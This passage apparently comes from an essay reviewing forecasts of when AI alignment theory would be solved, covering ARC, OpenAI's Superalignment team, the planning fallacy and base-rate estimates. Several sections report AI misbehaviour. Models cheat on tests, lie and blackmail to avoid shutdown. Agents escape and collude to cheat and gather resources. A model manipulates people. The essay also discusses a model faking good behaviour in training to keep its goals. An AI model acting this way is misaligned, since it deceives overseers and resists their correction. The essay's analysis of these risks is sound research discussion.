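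ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs on *N* random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance of the output. ARC thinks that every network has an explanation, roughly as large as the network, that would let an algorithm match this accuracy in about the same time. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time. Statistically, this suggests that the output is nearly always 1, but the algorithm isn't allowed to conclude this unless the explanation provides a reason.

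An explanation could give the right average simply by containing it. To rule this out, ARC requires the explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. People might not be able to read such an explanation, since it could be as large and complicated as the network. ARC hopes that finding it would take about as much computing as training the network did, which would double the total computing needed.

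By the end of 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had algorithms that matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the volume of the overlap between randomly chosen regions. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how ARC beat sampling in 2026 on wide networks with random weights. The algorithm refines one from 2022, and ARC says it found the important refinements only because it had switched to the new goal. This supports having a goal that a researcher can fail to meet.

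Networks with random weights don't do anything useful, though. Training gives a network its abilities and any hidden intentions, and the work of explaining large trained networks has yet to be done. The original problem has also become less central. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan.

Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 after several years working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Success depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found explanations for surprising results. The second is that finding the explanation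 isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, and he gives this less than even odds.

Christiano wants to continue ARC's theoretical work because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's theory the best backup. He estimates that the work might, for example, cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. In 2017, Dewey gave MIRI's theory about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, similar to Christiano's estimate for ARC's. But Christiano expects a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if ARC's approach fails.

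### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was the boldest of the three plans. It announced a team that would aim to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

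OpenAI said the existing methods, which relied on people judging an AI's work, would fail for systems much smarter than people. It thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. The company seems to have based its deadline on when it might need a solution, much as the 2010 target was based on when nanotechnology was expected to arrive.

The route was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on enormous amounts of computing power. *AISN #14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, explains that this researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a more capable one, and so on. To make sure the first one could be trusted, OpenAI planned to:

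- train it with the help of other AIs that assist in judging work too difficult for people to judge alone
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that these tests catch them

OpenAI's plan to train AI to do alignment research was about a year old when the company launched its alignment initiative in 2023. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) notes that this was one of three approaches OpenAI's previous alignment team already had. OpenAI had described it in August 2022, probably the first time a leading AI company had made an automated alignment researcher part of its published plan. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised the company for having a plan and making it public.

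The plan is attractive because people would have to align only a system about as capable as themselves. OpenAI also argued that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. Wentworth disagreed, comparing people who outsource the research to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A client that confused can't recognise good work, so a better expert hardly helps. He thought the main limit on using AI for alignment research was how well people understood alignment themselves.

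Each side is right about some kinds of research. A computer can check a mathematical proof however clever its author was. But the plan depended on arguments that a training method would still work on a superintelligence, and there is no such check for those.

### What the team produced

The team published its main result in December 2023, in a paper on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. Since nobody can yet supervise a superintelligence, Collin Burns and colleagues had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on a task, used its imperfect answers to train GPT-4, and measured how much of the difference in ability GPT-4 recovered:

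(GPT-4's score − weak model's score) / (GPT-4's score with correct answers − weak model's score).

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and GPT-4 would score 90% if trained on correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 84% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. With an added technique that made GPT-4 rely more on its own predictions, the researchers recovered close to 80% of the gap on a range of language tasks. They recovered much less when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

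The result is encouraging because it shows that a strong model doesn't have to copy its supervisor's mistakes. However, GPT-4's training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, so the model may have needed only a hint about what the researchers wanted. An AI doing things no person has ever done wouldn't have that advantage.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months into its four-year plan. The remaining members moved to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received close to the promised 20%. Some of the team's work came out that summer, including a model that finds bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's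 criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it still expects to meet the 2027 date. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it might totally fail. These targets are for AI research in general, but the 2023 plan relied on this kind of automated researcher and was supposed to be complete eight months before the March 2028 target. A month later OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this would take more technical work.

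In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety committee. In the announcement he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". He was giving his own view and didn't mention the four-year deadline, but most of the four years had passed when the foundation published his statement.

### The three plans as forecasts

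OpenAI had the clearest deadline and a reasonable definition of success, which was evidence that would convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. But the announcement gave no dates for intermediate steps, so when the team closed, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been on schedule. OpenAI has published no review of how far the work got. It had also called the goal "incredibly ambitious" without giving a probability, so missing it would be better evidence that the plan was flawed than that anyone had misjudged the odds. A miss would also be weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because OpenAI broke up the team and apparently never gave it the resources.

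Wentworth's final goal was much vaguer, but he gave dates for the stages and reported most of the failures himself. He also stopped mentioning some estimates, including the eight-year one, which he hasn't mentioned in a review since 2022. Still, of the three records, only his is detailed enough to show how a forecaster went wrong. He was too optimistic about getting the theory to work in practice, and much too optimistic about other researchers converging on his problem.

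ARC started with a precise problem and a forecast that was very hard to prove wrong, but by 2026 it had a forecast that could be proved wrong fairly soon. ARC also changed its goals, which makes its record harder to follow, since beating random sampling helps with dishonest AIs only if several later steps also work. Still, ARC's next year will probably be more informative than OpenAI's deadline. If a well-staffed ARC can't explain even small trained networks, that will be evidence against the idea itself.

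## Why the early expectations missed

Yudkowsky in 2000, Wentworth in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023 had very different plans, and none has gone as hoped. There are at least six plausible reasons, which can all be true together. Some explain why people chose such early dates. Others explain why the theory still doesn't exist, which could be the case even if nobody had been too optimistic.

### Planning from the inside

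People who plan a project usually picture the steps and add up the time, which psychologists call taking the inside view. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the tendency to trust that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days. They took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own estimate. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of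 the students met even those. Other researchers have since found the same optimism about personal and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*.

Yudkowsky's forecast of January 2002 failed in the same way as the students' worst-case estimates, because even his deliberately widened range ended too early. Asking someone for a more cautious date doesn't help much if they base it on the same plan.

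In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction. Students seldom did this unprompted. When they thought aloud, they mostly described how the work would go, and they blamed each earlier delay on something specific to that occasion.

In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky set aside AI's past record, writing that there was "no long history of failure to contend with" even though researchers had been trying to build thinking machines for more than forty years. He counted only one earlier program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, as an attempt to design an actual mind, and he thought it had done pretty well. He also thought his existing ideas were enough to solve the basic research problems, though he expected to look back in five years and laugh at that belief. He knew such beliefs usually turn out wrong but still based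 his plan on this one, which is an almost pure example of the planning fallacy.

Wentworth's five-year estimate from 2021 also fits, because it came from eyeballing the rate of progress. OpenAI's deadline doesn't fit, because the company seems to have based it on when it might need a solution. The 2004 ranking of difficulties doesn't fit neatly either, because it had no schedule.

Ordinary planning optimism is also too small to explain the delay. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. With the same overrun, a ten-year plan made in 2000 would have finished in 2016. The Sydney Opera House, which many people consider the worst planning disaster, took about 16 years instead of six. With that overrun, the ten-year plan would finish around 2027, and nobody expects it to produce a finished alignment theory by then.

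Yudkowsky knew a way to correct overoptimistic forecasts. His essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever makes the present one special. But the advice is for projects "broadly similar" to earlier ones, and it isn't obvious what a theory of Friendly AI is similar to.

### Looking for a comparison

One possible explanation comes from the record of predictions about AI itself. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 such predictions that two SIAI researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, and 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty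 years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant without much risk of an embarrassing failure during their career.

The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The mistake makes the comparison unreliable, but the count of 34 doesn't depend on who was an expert.

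Yudkowsky's forecast for the rest of the field was in the middle of the cluster, but he was unusual in hoping to save 15 years by running things himself. In September 1999 he explained that AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he wasn't running things. He added that he would like to have it done by 2005.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that mostly takes money and effort, and people can predict it fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but not absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Experts in any field also do better when they make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A person forecasting alignment theory has neither advantage, although Wentworth's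 yearly reviews supply some of the missing feedback.

Famous conjectures are probably the best available data on insight. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how the research group AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when somebody proposed each one and when, if ever, somebody settled it. The fraction still open falls by half about every 117 years. At that rate the chance of settling a new conjecture within ten years is

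1 − 2^(−10/117) ≈ 6%,

and 88% of conjectures would still be open after 22 years.

The comparison is imperfect because people may remember an old conjecture either for being especially hard or for finally being proved, and these biases have opposite effects on the estimate. A conjecture also has an exact statement, which most of alignment theory still lacks. Progress in engineering is somewhat faster but leads to a similar conclusion. In the discussion of *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, its author listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress and found that the milestones took more than 50 years on average. The list left out the many projects that failed.

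Anyone who had used these comparisons in 2000 would have thought a theory by 2010 very unlikely, but only someone who saw the task as a research problem of this kind would have used them. Yudkowsky saw it as a large programming project whose main research problems he could already solve.

### Dates borrowed from a danger

The target of 2010 came from a guess about nanotechnology, and OpenAI's deadline of July 2027 probably came from a guess about superintelligence. Choosing a date this way can be reasonable. One person's work matters most if the danger comes early, since many other people will have time to work on the problem if it comes late. A planner may therefore do best to prepare for an early date even if they don't think it the most likely. The 2000 plan had a section on what to do if nanotechnology came first, including survival stations in space.

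Knowing when the danger will arrive doesn't help predict how long the work will take. Deadlines do affect ordinary work. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about three quarters of their projects on the day they were due. But a student can work faster or write a shorter essay, and no one knows how to do the equivalent for a theory that is missing an idea.

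A forecast can also change when someone starts using it to set deadlines. In January 2001 Yudkowsky gave four reasons for moving his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. One was that he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to expect a pension and started asking when he had to do things to get them done before the Singularity. Planning calls for an early date rather than the latest plausible one, which is what the pension question calls for, so this change of question can move a forecast years earlier without any news about AI.

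This explanation accounts for the two big targets but little else. Wentworth didn't get his five-year figure from a deadline, and a remark that one problem is harder than another doesn't include a date.

### Difficulty judged by feel

Yudkowsky judged in 2001 that Friendliness would need relatively little programming, and in 2004 that stable goals were "relatively straightforward". He made both judgments before anyone had seriously tried to do the work, and while his ideas were changing very fast. The CEV essay opens with a warning that it should stay current until late June, when Yudkowsky planned "to have an unexpected insight", and a note adds that the insight actually took two days.

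A problem feels easy when people can picture the answer, and Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle only when someone tries to write out the proof. By 2013, Yudkowsky had tried to do this and expected stability to take up 90% of the effort.

His ranking of the three problems may still have been right, because people may be better at judging which of two tasks will take longer than at judging how long either will take. In the thesis study, most students were too optimistic, but those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

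OpenAI's plan also relied on judging difficulty by feel, since it assumed that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it. Even if that is true, checking could still be too hard. The Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge is the clearest exception, because its researchers tried to break every proposal before trusting it. They still haven't solved the problem, so judging difficulty by feel can't fully explain why the early expectations missed.

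### More problems than anyone had counted

In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky summed up his strategy as gathering people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there" and finding money to fund them. This strategy works if the problems are visible from the start.

Many early expectations missed because work on the original problems raised new ones. In decision theory, Wei Dai appeared to have found a solution in 2009, but by 2023 it had led to seven open problems. Research on stable self-modification began with a question about proofs and led to questions about probabilities and trust.

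Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, also points out that researchers can often break a question into smaller ones, but one of these may contain nearly all the difficulty. Researchers may then solve nine out of ten and still have nearly all the work left to do.

This account explains well why research on agents took so long, but not the early dates. The plan to build an AI and hope for the best ended in 2002, before anyone had studied the problem long enough to see it grow. One part of the problem also shrank, because training on text gave developers a usable model of human values.

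### A theory for a different machine

Early alignment theory was meant for an AI that people would write by hand. *What I Think, If Not Why*, from 2008, describes the aim as an AI built with deep insight, with a guarantee that its values would survive a billion changes to its own code. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that year, Yudkowsky pictured a small programming team building "a brain in a box in a basement". Garfinkel, who quotes this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thinks the view reflected the AI of its time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. Hanson didn't foresee modern machine learning either, but he gave more weight to computing power and data.

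Yudkowsky had considered another route. The CEV essay lists ways to wipe out the human species that are easier than building a Friendly AI. One is to search for a few designs that work, without necessarily understanding why, and then tack them together into something that improves itself. The first step fairly describes how companies have developed AI since. He treated that route as a danger to avoid, so he didn't work on a theory for it.

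This mismatch explains very well why results like logical induction went unused, but it doesn't explain why the theory is unfinished. Researchers still don't have a full account of how a self-modifying agent could keep its goals, even for an idealised agent with a known goal. The mismatch set the field back some years, but Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had trained networks in view from the start, and their work has also been slow and hasn't yet produced a theory.

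### Too few people

The computer scientist John McCarthy once said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky quoted this in the 2000 plan and hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler would be enough. Eric Drexler had popularised nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wanted to do the same for AI. He also warned against what he called a shoestring operation, one that relies on willpower because it lacks resources. He tried not to assume lucky events in the plan, but he assumed that somebody would provide the money.

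SIAI ran on very little money for most of its first decade, and agent foundations was still a tiny field in 2025. If the problem takes a few hundred person-years of good work, the small scale of the effort is enough to explain why nobody has solved it.

A lack of resources doesn't explain the bad forecasts well, because the forecasters knew how many people they had. When the 2002 forecast was made, SIAI had already given up the idea of an industry and was planning on a small private team. MIRI's private programme had money and still failed. The explanation fits OpenAI's team better, since the team apparently never got the computing power that its plan relied on.

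The theory is late probably mainly because there were too few researchers and many unexpected problems. The best explanation for why the predicted dates were so early is that Yudkowsky trusted an untested design.

### What 22 years of failure imply

Suppose that all we know about a problem is that people have failed to solve it for *T* years. What is the chance that somebody solves it in the next *d* years? One simple approach assumes that the present is equally likely to be any moment in the period when the problem is open. The solution then comes within *d* years only if we have already reached the last *d*/(*T* + *d*) of that period, so the chance is

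*d* / (*T* + *d*).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) reach the same formula by another route in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures in a row, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 2). Their example is a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Counting the decade as one trial gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade, while counting it as ten one-year trials gives 11/21, or about 52%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches one half, which agrees with the formula. Statisticians call the underlying assumption a scale-free prior, because it favours no particular unit of time.

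If we count from the ranking of 2004, *T* is 22 years. For the next four years the formula gives

4 / (22 + 4) ≈ 15%.

But the years were not alike. In 2005 one or two people were working on the theory, while by 2025 technical AI safety as a whole had about 600. Cotton-Barratt therefore measures the past in resources spent. Suppose the next four years bring three times as much effort as all the years so far, as they would if the running total doubled every two years. Then *d* is three times *T*, and the chance is

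3 / (1 + 3) = 75%.

The same history of failure is weaker evidence if we measure it in effort rather than years, because most of the effort is still to come, while the next four years add little to the time already spent. The estimate also depends on whose effort we count. If we count only agent foundations, the next four years may add very little effort because MIRI's team is gone, and the chance of success could be below 15%.

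| Assumption | Chance of success in the next four years |
|---|---|
| 22 years of failure, counted from 2004 | 15% |
| 26 years of failure, counted from 2000 | 13% |
| Three times all past effort still to come | 75% |
| The same effort, with each doubling equally likely to succeed, up to 1,000 times the effort so far | 20% |
| The rate at which people settle famous conjectures | 2% |

The 20% comes from another model that Cotton-Barratt proposes for problems whose difficulty we can't guess even to within a factor of ten. Adding three times the past effort doubles the total twice, and reaching 1,000 times the original total takes about ten doublings, so the chance is about two in ten. This is far below 75% because the model gives much more weight to the possibility that the problem needs hundreds of times the work done so far. The basic formula gives only a 1% chance that it needs more than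 a hundred times.

All of these figures apply only if the problem has a solution. For someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that no such theory exists, the 15% falls to about 10%. The figures are also for a single event, whereas alignment theory has several parts that can each be stated, solved on paper or trusted at different times. If it needs two independent breakthroughs and each has a 15% chance, the chance of getting both is about 2%.

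The formula is least reliable when a problem is new. In 2001, after one year of work at SIAI, it would have given a 90% chance of success by 2010. A forecaster who used it would have been as optimistic as Yudkowsky while claiming to take the outside view. Sevilla and Erdil warn about this case, where there has been little time to fail but other knowledge suggests a long wait. In 2021, Open Philanthropy found severe problems with Laplace's rule while estimating when AGI would arrive. Its replacement requires the forecaster to choose, among other things, when to start counting and how likely the first attempt was to succeed. Those choices largely determine the answer, but other people can see them.

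Sempere (2023) is testing how well such rules work for research. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* lists 206 open conjectures and the year each was proposed. Based only on their ages, Laplace's rule implies that mathematicians should settle 6 to 16 of them in three years and 11 to 24 in five. The five-year period runs to about the end of 2027, so it includes the burst of AI solutions to long-open problems that Quanta Magazine (2026) describes. If the count exceeds the predicted range, the most likely reason will be that much more effort now goes into mathematics each year than it used to.

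### Reasons to learn little from this record

All the forecasts of an early theory depend on the same event, somebody finding the theory. If that had happened in 2009, most of the forecasts would have looked good. Nobody found it, so it is misleading to count five or ten separate failures when there has been, in effect, one that several people didn't expect.

The forecasts also come from very few people. Yudkowsky produced most of those made before 2010, so a habit of his can be mistaken for a general pattern in research. Later readers have probably skewed the sample further, because people tend to repeat the most extreme predictions and forget the dull ones. With six explanations and fewer than a dozen cases, it's also easy to fit one to each case after the fact.

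Some targets were mistaken for forecasts. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine published a list of predicted dates for the Singularity that gave Yudkowsky's as 2005. Yudkowsky meant 2005 as a target and the early end of his range, never as the most likely date. Critics who score it as a prediction are therefore judging his ambition rather than his forecasting.

These are good reasons not to calculate an average error from the early record and apply it to people working now. They are weaker reasons against drawing lessons from the documents themselves, because Yudkowsky wrote down why he expected to succeed, and a reader can check each of those reasons without a large sample.

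## Whether present estimates repeat the errors

The best-known recent statements about alignment concern how hard it is, and none gives a year for a finished theory. The people who made them have far more evidence than anyone had in 2000, because they can test the systems that worry them. They still disagree about whether present methods will be enough, whether the hard part has begun, and whether anyone can solve alignment before AI is smarter than people.

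### Solvable, unsolved or too late

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) takes the most hopeful view, writing that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that had a four-year target, now works on alignment at Anthropic. He was nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests, lied, and in staged scenarios blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says "didn't age well", because fairly simple changes to the training fixed much of the trouble. Some extra training data aimed at behaviour like the blackmail cut such behaviour to almost nothing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was still that low when he wrote.

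Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One model gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to draw the model under test into bad behaviour. Another model then judges the transcript. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved in September 2025 and again in November, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time.

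He accepts that this is alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models do. Once they can't, developers will be trying to raise a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He calls that problem unsolved but thinks people may not have to solve it themselves. They need an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it, and he thinks such an AI is in sight.

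His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, starts from nearly the same facts. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he would probably choose the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a typical person. He rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale devised by Christopher Olah, also of Anthropic. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can detect, the problem would be about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed at that. He thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, though he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as settling whether P equals NP.

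Engineers were selling steam engines more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of how they work in 1824. If alignment is similar, developers could succeed without a theory, and one might follow much later. But steam engineers could build a better boiler after one burst, and AI developers may not be able to try again after a serious failure.

In early 2024 Hubinger had described three ways a model might acquire bad goals and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. Nearly two years later he went through them again:

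| Source of the bad goals | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a harmful character the model can imitate | 10–15% | No new figure; developers have met only the easy version |
| A great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | No new figure; still the most worrying, and mostly not yet met |

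If we take the middle of each range and treat the three risks as independent, the total risk fell only from 37% to 34%. Hubinger did not combine the estimates himself, and the risks probably overlap, but the small drop shows how little he had learned about the problems that worry him most. An AI trained to run a business for years is rewarded for gathering money and influence. If it became an agent with long-term goals, it would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed those goals. Training that rewards only results would then stop correcting the goals.

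Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In 2025 they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They wrote that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Soares has denied that he considers alignment extraordinarily hard in purely technical terms. He is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the parts he considers central.

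Most estimates of risk also depend on how much care people are expected to take. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks political will and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in November 2026 that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover. Two people who agree exactly about how hard alignment is could still give figures this far apart if they imagine different amounts of care.

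### What surveys of researchers add

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. They described the alignment problem to some of the respondents and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. About 57% of those asked said it was harder or much harder. This difficulty ranking has held up so far, because developers have solved many of the other problems in the meantime.

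Respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that results only a few years old may no longer be valid, because the release of ChatGPT changed many minds.

That paper reports a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek resources and protect themselves. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. This may be because reading the arguments made people worry, or because worried people were more likely to read them.

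Specialists in alignment have been gloomier about the field's progress. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, found that few of the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed thought in 2024 that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in general, only 3% gave answers about existential risk to an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI.

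The most recent results are about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Respondents could favour this because they think alignment is very hard, because they think it is manageable with a few more years, or because they worry about jobs or weapons.

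Wording is a problem even in polls meant for specialists. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put their statements to 14 people they describe as alignment researchers, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. One reader complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms.

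The people who answer may not be typical either. A researcher who ignored the AI Impacts invitation told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that such surveys probably attract junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Respondents get no feedback on whether alignment was as hard as they said, so these surveys mostly measure how many people share an untested opinion.

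### The hopeful estimates and the old mistakes

Leike is in a much better position to make forecasts than Yudkowsky was in 2001. Yudkowsky changed his forecast because of a design he had never tested, whereas Leike can check his predictions against a new model every few months. He could tell within a year that his memo was wrong. Because he gets feedback so quickly, his expectations about the next model deserve a good deal of trust.

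His expectations about superintelligence don't get that feedback, and here he relies on something closer to the old inside view. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, then an AI as good as people at the research can work it out too. This is true, but it says nothing about how long it would take. Suppose the work would take people 50 years, and AI does 95% of it almost instantly while the other 5% still goes at human speed. The whole project is then

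1 / 0.05 = 20

times as fast, and takes two and a half years. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. But if those decisions are what AI does badly, they determine how long the project takes.

He may also be counting too few problems. Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where answers can't be scored reliably. They made little progress and don't really know why. If one part of alignment contains nearly all the difficulty, these tasks are an obvious candidate.

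New problems have also appeared since Leike wrote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In a similar incident during testing, an Anthropic model manipulated people. Developers may find simple fixes for these problems too, but Leike's 2025 evidence came from models that had had few opportunities to behave this way.

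Researchers now study the same kind of system that companies sell, which MIRI did not, but they may still be preparing for the wrong machine. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may misbehave in a different way from current ones. A language model can play many characters, including a robot from science fiction and its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. A weak model plays the superintelligence badly, so training that rewards success doesn't favour that character. As the model gets better at playing it, training may start to select it. Hubinger thinks that blackmail in a test comes from something like the science-fiction character, which is easy to catch. A harmful character based on a realistic superintelligence would be much better at hiding.

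This is a plausible reason why success with today's models might not carry over, though nobody has yet shown it happening. A reader of Hubinger's essay thought Hubinger was ignoring the good news that developers have built very capable AI and it has not become the ruthless optimiser people feared. The reader argued that pretraining starts a model with mostly harmless tendencies, and that overcoming them would take far more reinforcement learning than developers are likely to use. That would make the hard case much less likely to arise, but the argument depends on how much companies train models on long tasks, and they have strong commercial reasons to do more.

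### Whether the pessimists overcorrect

Someone who has badly underestimated a problem may overestimate it the next time. When Yudkowsky gave up his early plan in 2002, he concluded that he must not go ahead until he positively knew it was safe. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to build something that could kill everyone. But the lack of a proof of safety is only a reason to wait, and concluding that disaster is the expected outcome takes other evidence.

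MIRI relies mainly on argument, as it did in 2001. Yudkowsky was then very confident about how a machine nobody had built would behave, and in some ways he still is. The failure of MIRI's own programmes adds little evidence, because the teams were small and most of the theory was for another kind of AI. MIRI also failed to anticipate that developers would get a usable model of human values before they had dangerous AI, regardless of who is right in the dispute with Matthew Barnett about its exact claims.

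A pessimist can correctly reply that none of these systems is superintelligent. But if good behaviour by weaker systems never counts, it's hard to say what could change a pessimist's mind in time. Bad behaviour is also weak evidence for pessimism, because if the agents of 2026 had caused no trouble, MIRI could have said that they were too weak to try or clever enough to wait.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people stop and rethink their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in mid-2025, with AGI still just around the corner. Valentine compared talk about the danger from AI to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a repeating sound seems to rise forever. Valentine couldn't define "basically the same" precisely, but AI has changed so much since mid-2025 that the condition is unlikely to be met. This supports the pessimists' expectations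 about what AI would be able to do, but is much weaker evidence about whether it will try to kill anyone.

A few pessimistic estimates are easier to score. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as giving "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI misalignment will stop people from going about life normally. If this doesn't happen by November 2027, Shlegeris gets a Brier score of 0.04, and someone who said 2% gets 0.0004. Both are good scores, so one year without such a disruption would hardly distinguish the two forecasters. Hubinger, whom wennerberg also quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If that happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so pessimists can build a good record only from smaller disasters.

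Hubinger's position on difficulty is the least likely to repeat the old errors. He mostly claims that the evidence so far concerns the easy cases, which is correct. But the claim is modest and gives little help in estimating how many years the hard cases will take.

### Machines that prove theorems

In 2000 Yudkowsky could only hope that more researchers would join him. Developers can now run thousands of AI systems as researchers at once, which is the best reason to think that forecasts based on the past will be wrong.

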